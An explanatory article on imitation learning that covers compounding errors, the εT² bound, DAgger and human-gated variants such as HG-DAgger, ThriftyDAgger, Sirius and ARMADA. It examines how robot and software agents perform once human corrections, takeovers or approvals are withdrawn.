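# What happens to agent behaviour when human corrections are withdrawn

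## How corrections shape a policy and why errors can compound without them

Many robots and software agents learn or work while someone corrects their mistakes. For example, a safety driver may grab the wheel of a test car, or a programmer may reject a coding agent's proposed edit. The overseer is usually a person, though in much recent work on language models it is a stronger model. How the agent behaves once the corrections stop is a separate question from how well it behaves while they last. Roboticists have worked on this question since 1989, when Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a vehicle from camera images.

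*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains how errors compound using the example of a car in a video game. A program steers left or right based on each picture of the road, and it has learnt to do so from recordings of a person who kept to the middle. Sooner or later it steers left where the person would have steered right. If somebody with a second controller steers back at once, the next picture again shows the middle of the road, and the program has made only one poor choice. If nobody corrects it, the next picture shows the road from an angle that rarely occurs in the recordings, so the program is more likely to choose wrongly again. That takes the car closer to the edge, where there are even fewer recordings to learn from, and the car often ends up off the road. The program is equally good in both cases, but the corrections keep returning the car to situations the program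 has learnt to handle.

### The terms

A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, by which an agent picks its next action based on what it has observed. The *expert* supplies correct actions, and the *learner* is the agent that trains on them; many papers call them teacher and student. The expert can be a human, a scripted controller or an existing policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions in one full run of an agent, and the *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps in that run.

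A *correction* is any action, label, takeover, block or instruction by which an overseer changes what the agent does or learns. *Behavioural cloning* uses no corrections on the learner's own runs. Engineers record an expert at work and train a policy to give the expert's action for each recorded observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the policy's actions affect what it observes next. If a cloned driving policy steers wrongly, for example, its next view of the road changes. When the policy acts by itself, it therefore meets situations that differ from those it trained on, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. Testing the policy on recordings held back from training does not expose the problem, because those recordings also come from the expert's runs.

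A better learning algorithm can make first mistakes rarer but is unlikely to eliminate them. Santana lists the usual causes: a network too small to copy the expert, too few demonstrations, some randomness in the environment, noisy sensors, and controls that respond late. The obvious remedy is *on-policy data*, meaning data from situations that the learner itself reached. DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects such data by repeatedly running the learner and having the expert label the states the learner visits.

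The learner's mistakes can also feed back through its own past actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking nearly always keeps braking, so "repeat the last action" predicts the recorded action very well. A cloned policy that has learned this rule will keep braking after one mistaken touch of the brake.

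Something similar can happen to a *language-model agent*, a language model that acts over many turns by calling tools and reading the results. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a stronger model as the expert instead of a person, defines the agent's state as its whole interaction history: the task, every action so far and every result. So a wrong edit at turn three is part of the input at every later turn, even if the agent later undoes it in the code.

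### Why loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on how much compounding errors can cost the learner in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Each step has a cost between 0, when nothing is wrong, and 1, the worst a single step can be. The bound depends on ε, the chance that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. Training by cloning reduces ε, and a test on held-back recordings estimates it. Over a run of T steps, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

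The proof in Sokolov's Heidelberg University lecture *Behavioral Cloning* (2018) separates runs in which the learner has made no mistake so far from runs in which it has made at least one.

1. Write εₜ for the chance of a mistake at step t on the expert's states. The T values of εₜ average to ε, so they add up to εT.
2. If the learner has made no mistake before step t, it has done exactly what the expert would have done and stands in a state from the expert's own runs. The only extra cost it can incur now comes from a mistake at this very step. That adds at most εₜ to the expected cost.
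3. If the learner has already made a mistake, it could be anywhere, and the proof assumes the full cost of 1. To be in this position the learner must have erred at one of the earlier steps, so the chance of it is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ₋₁.
4. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ. Now add this up over the whole run. The term ε₁ occurs T times, ε₂ occurs T − 1 times, and the last term once. Counting every one of them T times can only make the sum larger, and gives T × εT = εT².

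One factor of T arises because a longer run gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, and the other because each mistake can lead to errors at every later step.

Now suppose a corrector undoes each mistake before the next step begins. The learner then starts every step from the expert's states, so the third part of the argument no longer applies and each step adds just εₜ to the loss. The total loss is εT, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

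Some mistakes take several steps to repair, and others can't be repaired at all. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, account for this with a quantity u, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their bound comes from comparing a run in which the learner acts for t − 1 steps and the expert finishes with one in which the learner acts for t steps and the expert finishes. The costs of the two runs can differ only if the learner errs at step t, and then by at most u on average. With an average error rate of ε over T steps, these differences add up to at most uεT. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. If the mistake can't be repaired, as when a car has gone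 over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

The ε in this second bound differs from the ε in the first because Ross and colleagues measure it on the states that the *learner* reaches. A cloned policy may have a low error rate on the expert's states but a high one on the states it reaches itself, and nothing in its training would show this.

Corrections can reduce the growth of error from εT² to εT in two ways. An overseer can repair each error as it happens, which keeps the agent in familiar states but doesn't necessarily teach it anything. Or the expert's corrections can go into the training data, so that the policy itself learns to act well in the states its errors lead to. The agent's behaviour may look the same in both cases while the overseer is present, but only the improvement in the policy remains after the overseer leaves.

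### A worked example

If an agent makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at every step and never recovers, its first mistake makes that step and every later one bad. The chance that step t is bad is then 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Summing this over the run gives the expected number of bad steps, shown here beside the figure for immediate repair and Ross and Bagnell's upper limit.

| Steps in the run (T) | Each error repaired at once (εT) | No recovery | Upper limit (εT²) |
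|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Lengthening a run from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the loss. The chance that a run goes wrong rises from 9.5% to 18.1%, and the average loss in a run that goes wrong rises from about 51 steps to about 104.

The loss is spread unevenly across runs, which the averages don't show. About nine in ten of the 100-step runs are flawless, and the tenth typically loses half its steps. Someone who tested the agent on ten such runs would see no failures about 37% of the time.

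Quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because a run of T steps has at most T bad ones. At 1,000 steps the upper limit reaches 1,000, so it no longer rules anything out. Beyond that, growth in the "no recovery" column approaches linear, as nearly every additional step is bad. The square law describes growth only while runs are short enough that most of them contain no mistake.

The upper limit is roughly double the calculated loss in the shorter runs because the proof allows the mistakes to fall at the worst possible moment, the beginning. Sokolov gives an example with three states. The right action at the start leads to a safe state, where the expert stays for the rest of the run without loss. The wrong one leads to a trap, where the learner keeps choosing wrongly until the end. If the learner errs at the start with probability εT and never in the safe state, its average error on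 the expert's states is still ε, because the start is only one of T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, one run in ten falls into the trap and loses all 100 steps, an expected loss of 10. That is exactly εT², so no smaller upper limit can hold for all tasks. Janson (2024) uses a nearly identical example in a Harvard lecture, *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, and points out that the problem doesn't show up in training because the expert never visits the trap, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there.

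### Why the bound is not a forecast

The example assumes a constant error rate and no self-recovery, which is an agent's repair of its own error without outside help. Neither assumption has to hold. Errors may cluster in the hard parts of a task, and an agent may recover by itself. If the agent in the example had a one-in-ten chance at each bad step of getting back on course, the expected number of bad steps would fall from 4.9 to 0.9 for 100 steps and from 18.8 to 1.9 for 200. Growth would then be close to linear, even without corrections. Bagnell suggests reading T as an *effective* horizon, or how long one mistake can keep doing damage. For this agent, that is about ten steps, regardless of the length of the run.

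Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by how much of this trouble to expect:

- In the easy ones the learner is able to represent the expert's policy exactly, so with enough data ε can go to zero and there is nothing left to compound.
- In the hard ones it cannot, and its mistakes lead to states that the expert never visits. Here quadratic loss is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can go back to the expert.
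- In between are problems where the learner is imperfect but the expert's recordings include at least a few examples of every state the learner will reach. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of cloning is at most uCεT, which is linear in T for fixed u and C.

They suspect that the in-between problems are fairly common in practice, which would explain why engineers so often find that cloning works. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) goes further and shows that cloning can achieve linear dependence on the horizon under suitable conditions. So εT² is the worst case when only the error rate on the expert's states is known. Predicting how a particular agent will do also requires knowing where its mistakes lead and whether it can recover from them.

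### Three ways in which corrections stop

*Withdrawal* means ending corrections, either at once or in stages. The term covers three different events, and the mathematics applies differently to each.

In the simplest form of this arrangement, the expert only labels what the right action would have been, while the learner's own action goes ahead. The learner already acts unaided during training, so its runs do not change when training ends and the labels stop. However, it can no longer learn from new mistakes. If conditions later change, such as when the car moves to another track, the old labels may not cover the states the learner now reaches. Some schemes also let the expert act on a share of the steps during training and reduce that share over time. In those schemes, the learner loses live help as well as labels.

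**Takeovers stop during operation.** In a *takeover*, the expert takes control for one or more steps. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place, but whose gripper closes without securing the cup. If a person puts the cup in the gripper, the robot can carry on with the washing. Otherwise, it has to notice the miss and try again, or it will go through the rest of the task with an empty gripper. Withdrawing takeovers changes the agent's situation immediately, because the agent has to deal with the results of errors that someone else used to fix. This brings back the case in the proof where the learner has already made a mistake. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding help the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

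**A person stops approving actions.** An approver steps in before an action takes effect, so a blocked action does no damage. Without the approver, the action goes ahead. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the choice among these as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Someone can therefore withdraw approval by changing a setting, without changing the policy. Oversight can continue in another form after approval ends. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, increasingly let it proceed without checking each action, but they also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual.

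### What can happen afterwards

After any of these, errors may *compound*, meaning that loss grows faster than the number of steps because one mistake leads to situations where further mistakes are more likely. Or the agent may turn out to have *depended on its corrector*, making mistakes at a steady rate that somebody used to catch and that it never learnt to avoid. Or it may *cope*, performing about as well as before. The first two can occur together, but they call for different remedies. An agent needs to learn how to recover from mistakes if its errors compound, and to stop making them in the first place if it depended on its corrector.

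Telling them apart requires testing runs of more than one length. A coding agent might propose a harmful command at one step in twenty while an approver blocks every one, so the log shows no harm. Without the approver, the agent averages 5 harmful steps in a run of 100, if the harm from each command is confined to its own step. The agent in the worked example, which errs once in a thousand steps but never recovers, averages 4.9 bad steps over the same length. Anyone who tests only 100-step runs will conclude that the two agents are equally bad and have the same problem. At 200 steps, the coding agent averages 10 bad steps and the other agent 18.8.

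A record of interventions from before the withdrawal would also have distinguished the two agents, if somebody had kept one. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps, turns or runs in which an overseer steps in. It was one step in twenty for the coding agent and one in a thousand for the other. The second agent does worse at 200 steps even though its rate was lower, because the rate measures how often an agent needed help, not how much each intervention helped.

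A high intervention rate can also make an agent look less capable than it is. An overseer who takes over at the first sign of error will intervene often, even if the agent would have corrected itself two steps later. To find out whether the agent can recover on its own, the overseer has to let some mistakes continue for a few steps, preferably where they would do little harm.

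## Kart and Mario players trained by dataset aggregation

Dean Pomerleau encountered the recovery problem about twenty years before Ross and colleagues published DAgger. His ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989) trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the steering direction that would bring the van to the middle of the road. The picture generator varied the van's position, so the training set included many off-centre views. The van then drove itself along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted to train the network next on real roads with a person driving, and warned that it would then also need examples of how to return to the middle after a mistake.

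A good driver supplies almost no such examples. When Pomerleau moved to real roads in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he generated them in software. The program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be elsewhere on the road. It also adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each new position. About five minutes of human driving was then enough to train a network for a given type of road.

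In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) worked out the new directions by assuming that the driver was aiming for a point two or three seconds ahead and calculating the arc that would take the displaced van to the same point. He also considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose, but swerving in traffic is dangerous. Someone would also have had to switch off the learning during every swerve away from the middle, or the network would have learnt to swerve too.

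Pomerleau tested the remedy on a bicycle path. A network trained on the unaltered camera images soon drove off the right-hand side. With shifted and rotated copies added to the training images, the van stayed on the path for the whole 100 metres, on average 29 cm to the right of centre. Keeping a varied stock of 200 older images in the training set cut that average to under 3 cm. Robohub's *dart noise injection for robust imitation learning*, a much later account, attributes ALVINN's drifting to the lack of data from the side of the road. Pomerleau, however, said the network failed on the bicycle path because the training drive had ended with a long right turn, which it had learnt too well. The altered images help with both problems, so we can't tell from his test how much of the failure came from a lack of recovery examples.

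Shifting images works for road driving because simple geometry gives the right steering from any nearby position. No such formula exists for a game character pressed against a wall. The alternative is to let the learner make mistakes and have an expert label what it should have done in the situations it reaches.

### The DAgger loop

The algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed goes as follows.

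1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy at all as the learner.
2. Begin a round by setting the mixing weight β, a number between 0 and 1. At every step of the coming runs, the expert's action takes effect with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
3. Run this mixture of expert and learner for T steps, once or several times.
4. For every state that comes up, record the action the expert would choose, no matter which of the two was in control.
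5. Add these records to the data from all earlier rounds.
6. Train a new learner on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
7. After N rounds, compare the learners from all the rounds on validation data and keep the best.

Ross and colleagues usually set β to 1 in the first round, which makes that round behavioural cloning. In later rounds β can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor each time. Their proof only requires the average of β over all the rounds to tend to zero.

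So DAgger already withdraws the expert's control in stages. As β falls, the expert repairs fewer of the learner's mistakes, and the learner has to act in more of the situations those mistakes lead to. The expert still labels every step until training ends, when the labels stop all at once. In the late rounds, the expert therefore does as much work as before but has no influence on the runs.

Even a small β leaves the expert considerable influence. If β is 5% and a run has 150 steps, about the length of a completed Mario stage, the expert acts seven or eight times per run on average, and any of those actions may undo an error before it compounds. In a run of T steps, the chance that the expert acts at least once is at most Tβ. Ross and colleagues use this to bound how far the mixed runs can differ from unaided ones, but the bound is informative only when β is below 1/T. For 150 steps, a β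 that halves every round falls below that threshold in round 9, and one that shrinks by a tenth every round does so in round 49.

### No-regret learning and the guarantee

The proof relies on online learning, the study of methods that must make each choice before receiving the data used to judge it. In each round, the method chooses a policy and then receives that policy's loss. Its *regret* is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over those rounds. A *no-regret* method is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Such a method can still have a high loss if even the best single policy does badly.

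Retraining on all the data so far selects, in every round, the policy that would have done best on that data. This is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with one lowest point. For the kart, Ross and colleagues minimised squared error with a penalty on large weights, which is strongly convex.

Once β is negligible, the data in each round come from the current learner's own runs, so its loss in that round measures how much it disagrees with the expert on states it reached by itself. The best single policy has an average loss of ε_N on the data from all N rounds. If regret is near zero, the learners' average loss on their own states is close to ε_N. At least one learner must do as well as the average, so its error rate on its own states is near ε_N.

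The rest follows from the earlier bound uεT, where u limits the cost of one error if the expert takes over at once. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, there is a learner for which

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ uTε_N + a constant.

As before, this only improves on cloning's worst case if u is much smaller than T. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, use the later name for this condition, μ-recoverability, and point out that it often fails where a single bad action has severe consequences. Because u describes how well the *expert* recovers, a low u doesn't mean that the learner can recover too.

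The number of rounds in this result assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires a number of rounds that grows with T². For a kart lap of about 1,000 steps, that would be on the order of a million rounds, ignoring constants. The experiments used 20, so the proof doesn't explain why they succeeded so quickly.

### When the learner cannot fit the expert's labels

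The guarantee is only useful if ε_N is small. Ross and colleagues therefore add an "error reduction" assumption that, whatever states come up, some policy the learner can represent agrees closely with the expert on them. This assumption fails when the learner is too simple, in which case the best policy in hindsight is poor even though regret still goes to zero.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a task in which DAgger does worse than cloning. A simulated robot has to move across a plane to a target. In one region the robot is four times as heavy, and the expert controls it by a different rule there. The learner can represent only one linear rule. The demonstrations stay out of the heavy region, so cloning matches the expert. Under DAgger the robot strays into the heavy region, the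 expert labels the correct actions there, and the learner has to fit one rule to two incompatible sets of labels. Over 200 trials, it failed to converge to the expert's performance.

On some tasks, DAgger provably has some chance of settling on a worse policy forever, even with unlimited data, while cloning finds the best one available. An unlucky first set of demonstrations can teach the learner to take a wrong turning. If its later choices match the expert's on that bad route, most of the new labels confirm its policy.

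DAgger can still help a simple learner. The same researchers generated 100 small grid worlds, in which a robot had to reach a goal without touching penalty squares. A linear learner that could not represent the expert's policy did better with DAgger than with demonstrations alone. With deep decision trees, which could represent it, the two methods did equally well. The benefit of DAgger seems to depend on whether the labels for recovering from mistakes conflict with those for the normal route. These labels evidently conflicted less in the grid worlds than in the task with two masses.

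### The kart results

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. The kart drove at a fixed speed on a floating track it could fall off at any point. The learner was a linear controller that set the steering five times a second, using the colours in a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The expert was a person with an analogue joystick. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. β was 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

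Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps, because good laps are much alike and none shows how to recover from a mistake. The second baseline, SMILe, is an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that also moves gradually from the expert's policy to a learnt one. Each round trains a new policy and adds it to a mixture, and the finished agent picks a policy at random from the mixture at every step. After 20 rounds the SMILe kart still fell about twice per lap, in part because it sometimes picked a bad policy. The DAgger kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

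At five images per second, 15 laps is about 50 minutes of driving, which is not much human effort for an agent that no longer needs help on this track. However, the game corrected the worst mistakes by putting the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. One error could therefore lead to a fall but not to a lap's worth of further errors. The number of falls per lap measures how often the kart failed to recover before the edge, but is little guide to how the kart would have done without the reset.

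### The Mario results

In Super Mario Bros., nobody put Mario back on course. Ross and colleagues measured how far he got before he died, ran out of time or finished, on randomly generated stages that were fairly easy for an average human player. Each stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long and had a 60-second time limit. The expert was a near-optimal planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of every action. The learner had only features of the last four images, such as the enemies and types of ground near Mario, along with Mario's own state and last six actions. It used four linear classifiers to decide whether to press the left, right, jump and speed buttons. Each round added 5,000 labelled steps to the training data.

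Cloning stagnated again because the cloned player often walked up to an obstacle and got stuck there. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of Mario standing right against one. DAgger and the other iterative methods overcame this problem because their learners also got stuck during training and then learned from the planner's labels how to get free.

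This experiment also compared ways of withdrawing the expert:

| Schedule for β | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Average distance per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero after round 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2,980 |
| Halved every round | 50% | 6% | 0.2% | almost 0% | 3,030 |
| Reduced by a tenth every round | 90% | 66% | 39% | 14% | still improving after round 20 |

Halving β did slightly better than stopping the expert's actions at once. Ross and colleagues suggest that the early unaided learners were often stuck in one place, which filled the dataset with near-identical states. An occasional action by the planner freed Mario and let him reach other situations. But the difference is under 2%, and Ross and colleagues write that dropping β to zero after the first round often works best in practice. The learner improved much more slowly under the slow schedule. These results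 give some reason to withdraw the expert over a few rounds, but no reason to take dozens.

DAgger beat SMILe, and it beat SEARN, a related method from language processing, at all ten SEARN settings tested. Still, its best players covered only about 70% of an average stage. One possible cause is that the planner's choices depended on information the learner never had, in which case no amount of labelling would have let the learner fit them.

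DAgger's benefit was much smaller in a third experiment, on handwriting, where an error had little effect on what came next. The learner read words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as one of its inputs. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which an earlier mistake couldn't change. When the learner had to rely on its own guesses, it got 83.6% of characters right if the previous letter had always been correct during training, and 85.5% if it had been trained with DAgger.

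### People label badly when they are not in control

People, unlike planners, give different labels when their actions have no effect. From the second kart lap onwards, the person with the joystick was steering a kart that did not respond. Labelling this way evidently worked well enough for one steering value at a fixed speed, but it caused trouble on real machines.

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to avoid trees. The drone flew itself while a pilot moved a joystick to indicate the correct turns. The pilot could easily tell whether to go left or right, but without seeing the drone respond to his commands, he often indicated turns that were too sharp, which the learner could then copy. He also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected. To help him, the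 researchers drew a line on the screen showing roughly where his command would have taken the drone, and let him label recordings at a third of the speed. After three rounds, the pilot no longer had to step in on any of the indoor test courses. In a dense forest, the drone averaged about 40 metres between failures, compared with 80 for the pilot.

Laskey and colleagues ran a pilot study with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from its neighbours. Each student first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations for one version of the policy. For the other, trained with DAgger, they watched 40 of the robot's own attempts and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and the DAgger policies about 40%.

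The gap could also have arisen because the robot's attempts led to awkward positions that are harder to learn from. To separate the two causes, the researchers had five of the students steer the arm again and then label their own runs, trying to reproduce what they had just done. The correlation between the labels and the actual controls was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. These were familiar positions, so the robot's mistakes can't explain the mismatch. The students also had a half-speed video and a display of the size of each command, much like the aids that had helped the drone pilot.

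Giving the person some control by setting β above zero also causes problems. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches back and forth at random, the driver perceives a lag in the steering and starts to overcorrect. A higher β gives the driver more control and makes training safer, but it also makes the method more like cloning. In their simulated driving task, β started at 0.85 and fell by 15% each round, and DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds. They suspect that the labels got worse as the drivers lost control, though they did not measure label quality directly. In their own variant, the person decides when to take control and keeps it until the car is safe again.

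## Robots and cars that people take over when they err

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) retrains the policy after each round, as DAgger does, but only the person's actions during takeovers go into the training data. The method depends on the driver keeping control for the whole takeover. The driver can then feel the car respond, so the recordings contain ordinary driving.

How much these takeovers are worth after the overseer has left depends a good deal on who decided to step in, and when.

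### When the person decides

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received its car's position, heading and speed, and the distances to the lane edges and to the nearest obstacle in each lane. It set the steering and speed. Training began with a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled actions. Five more rounds added 2,000 labels each, except HG-DAgger's last round, which added fewer because the policy could by then avoid trouble without the driver.

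For the trial on a real car, the obstacles existed only in software. A safety driver monitored the car while a second person, who could see the simulated obstacles, used a separate wheel and pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button gave it back. The finished policies then drove five fixed obstacle layouts by themselves:

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
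|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The crash rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. A car that leaves the road once per kilometre on average will still complete a kilometre without leaving it about 37% of the time, so this test can't show whether HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues say much the same and treat the result as a reason for further trials. The cloned policy's six departures from the road are harder to attribute to chance.

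The takeovers also helped predict where the policy would fail once it drove alone. The learner consisted of several networks, and Kelly and colleagues used the spread of their outputs as a measure of doubt. They logged the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the log to get a threshold. In simulation, they started the finished policy from states on either side of that threshold. It had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from low-doubt states, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 from high-doubt states.

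HG-DAgger requires somebody to watch all the time. Even an attentive person reacts with some delay, and Kelly and colleagues advise against the method where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, add that constant watching may exhaust people, since nobody knows in advance how many corrections the robot will need.

### When the robot asks

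Alternatively, the robot can request a takeover. In FIRE, a second network is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's. If several of the learner's actions in a row look unlike the expert's, the robot halts and prompts a person to say whether it is about to fail. The system halts less readily after the person says it was not, and more readily after a person has had to stop the robot unprompted. Halting is only an option in slow tasks, such as moving objects on a table.

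In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests help when a state is *novel* or *risky*. A state is novel if several policies, each trained on a different random sample of the data, produce conflicting actions. It is risky if another network estimates that the robot is unlikely to reach its goal from there. Novelty alone would miss familiar places where the robot tends to fail, such as a narrow opening. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's own and the estimated risk is well below the level that triggers a request. The gap between these two risk levels prevents control from switching back and forth.

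Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. A person gave 30 demonstrations and then helped during 10,000 further steps of training. The finished policies faced the task both with and without help:

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Success without help | Success with help | Person's share of actions, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
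| Behavioural cloning | nobody | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | robot | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 20% |
| HG-DAgger | person | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | robot | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the average numbers of human and robot actions in successful runs. SafeDAgger is an earlier method that requests human help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the person's.

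Policies trained with HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in every run with human help, but failed in 43% and 27% of runs, respectively, without it. SafeDAgger's policy depended most on the corrector. It succeeded in 85% of runs with help, but without help it did no better than behaviour cloning.

Results were similar for a surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. The cloned policy failed in all 15 attempts. With human help, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger both succeeded in all 15. Without it, HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 and ThriftyDAgger in 12, a difference too small to favour either method.

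Robots that asked for help also made better use of people's time. Ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger, the volunteers had to watch all three and decide when to step in, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots asked for help and completed 9.2, even though the volunteers were playing a card-matching game between requests.

### Intervention rates over rounds of deployment

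A robot can also start useful work before it is reliable if a person handles its failures. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) built such a system, called Sirius, in *Robot Learning on the Job*. A Franka arm worked on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a post and hanging a tool on a hook, and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Each task started with 30 to 80 demonstrations. One operator then watched the robot constantly and took over when necessary. Each round ended when the takeovers had produced a third as many samples as the original demonstrations, and the next round used a retrained policy.

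Retraining gives half of the total weight to the operator's takeovers and none to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, because those actions probably led to the problem. Fifteen actions last about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time.

The operator and the robot together completed every task, so Liu and colleagues scored the robot without the operator, over 100 trials per saved policy in simulation and 32 on the real arm. Its success rate rose over three rounds on all four tasks and ended 8% above the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% above them on the real arm. The share of steps that the operator controlled fell over the same rounds.

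*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) directly compares Sirius with a system, also called ARMADA, that replaces the constant watching with an alarm. The alarm compares the run so far with every demonstration and goes off if even the closest one differs too much. The robot then moves back to where it was before the trouble started, while a person restores the scene, for example by putting back marbles from a cup the robot knocked over. An idle operator then takes over, so a few people can look after many robots.

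Yu and colleagues used Flexiv Rizon 4 arms for four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They started each task with 50 demonstrations, then ran three rounds of operation, with retraining after the first and second.

| Change from the first round to the third, average of four tasks | Sirius | ARMADA |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention rate | down 8.8 points | down 23.3 points |
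| Success rate | less than a quarter of ARMADA's gain | up 25.9% |

ARMADA started with a higher intervention rate than Sirius, because moving back and restoring the scene takes human effort. Its rate therefore had more room to fall, so the drop of 23.3 points overstates its advantage in the final round. The "more than 4× increase in success rate" in the paper's summary compares the *gains* of the two systems, and ARMADA's own success rate did not quadruple.

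The gain in success is better evidence, and it was largest in hanging the mug and folding the towel, where Sirius hardly helped. A dropped mug often lands on its side, and even a person operating the arm then has trouble finishing the task. In terms of the earlier bound, one wrong action does a lot of damage even if the expert takes over immediately. Moving back to before the drop avoids this, and a version of ARMADA without this step improved much less. But the person's demonstrations then start from an upright mug, so the robot learns how to avoid dropping it but not what to do after a drop.

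Some failures remained after retraining. The robot often misjudged the mug's rotation or how deep its gripper sat on the cup. Yu and colleagues doubt that more corrections would solve this, because the robot can't learn the right response to something it doesn't perceive.

### What the intervention rate leaves out

Suppose an overseer takes over twice in a run of 400 steps, for 40 steps each time, so the intervention rate is 20%. The rate falls to 10% if retraining halves the number of mistakes. It also falls to 10% if the robot makes as many mistakes as before but the overseer responds to only half of them, or returns control after 20 steps instead of 40. The logs look similar in all three cases, but the robot has become better at working alone only in the first.

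Liu and colleagues found that takeovers in the nut task became fewer and shorter. They interpret this as growing trust, since the operator decides when to step in and when it is safe to return control. However, an operator's trust can grow faster than the robot's competence. They also warn that, because each experiment had a single operator, the results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk. The operator and robot together never failed a task, so the operator cannot have become careless enough to let a mistake ruin one, but may have let more small mistakes pass.

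If the robot decides when to ask for help, the decision no longer depends on the overseer's mood, but somebody has to set a threshold for asking. In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor chooses the share of steps at which the robot should ask for help. The system then sets its thresholds so that about that share of past states would have triggered a request. With a target of 1%, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Because the thresholds are based on the states the robot has visited, the request rate should stay near the target even as the robot improves, so it is a poor measure of progress.

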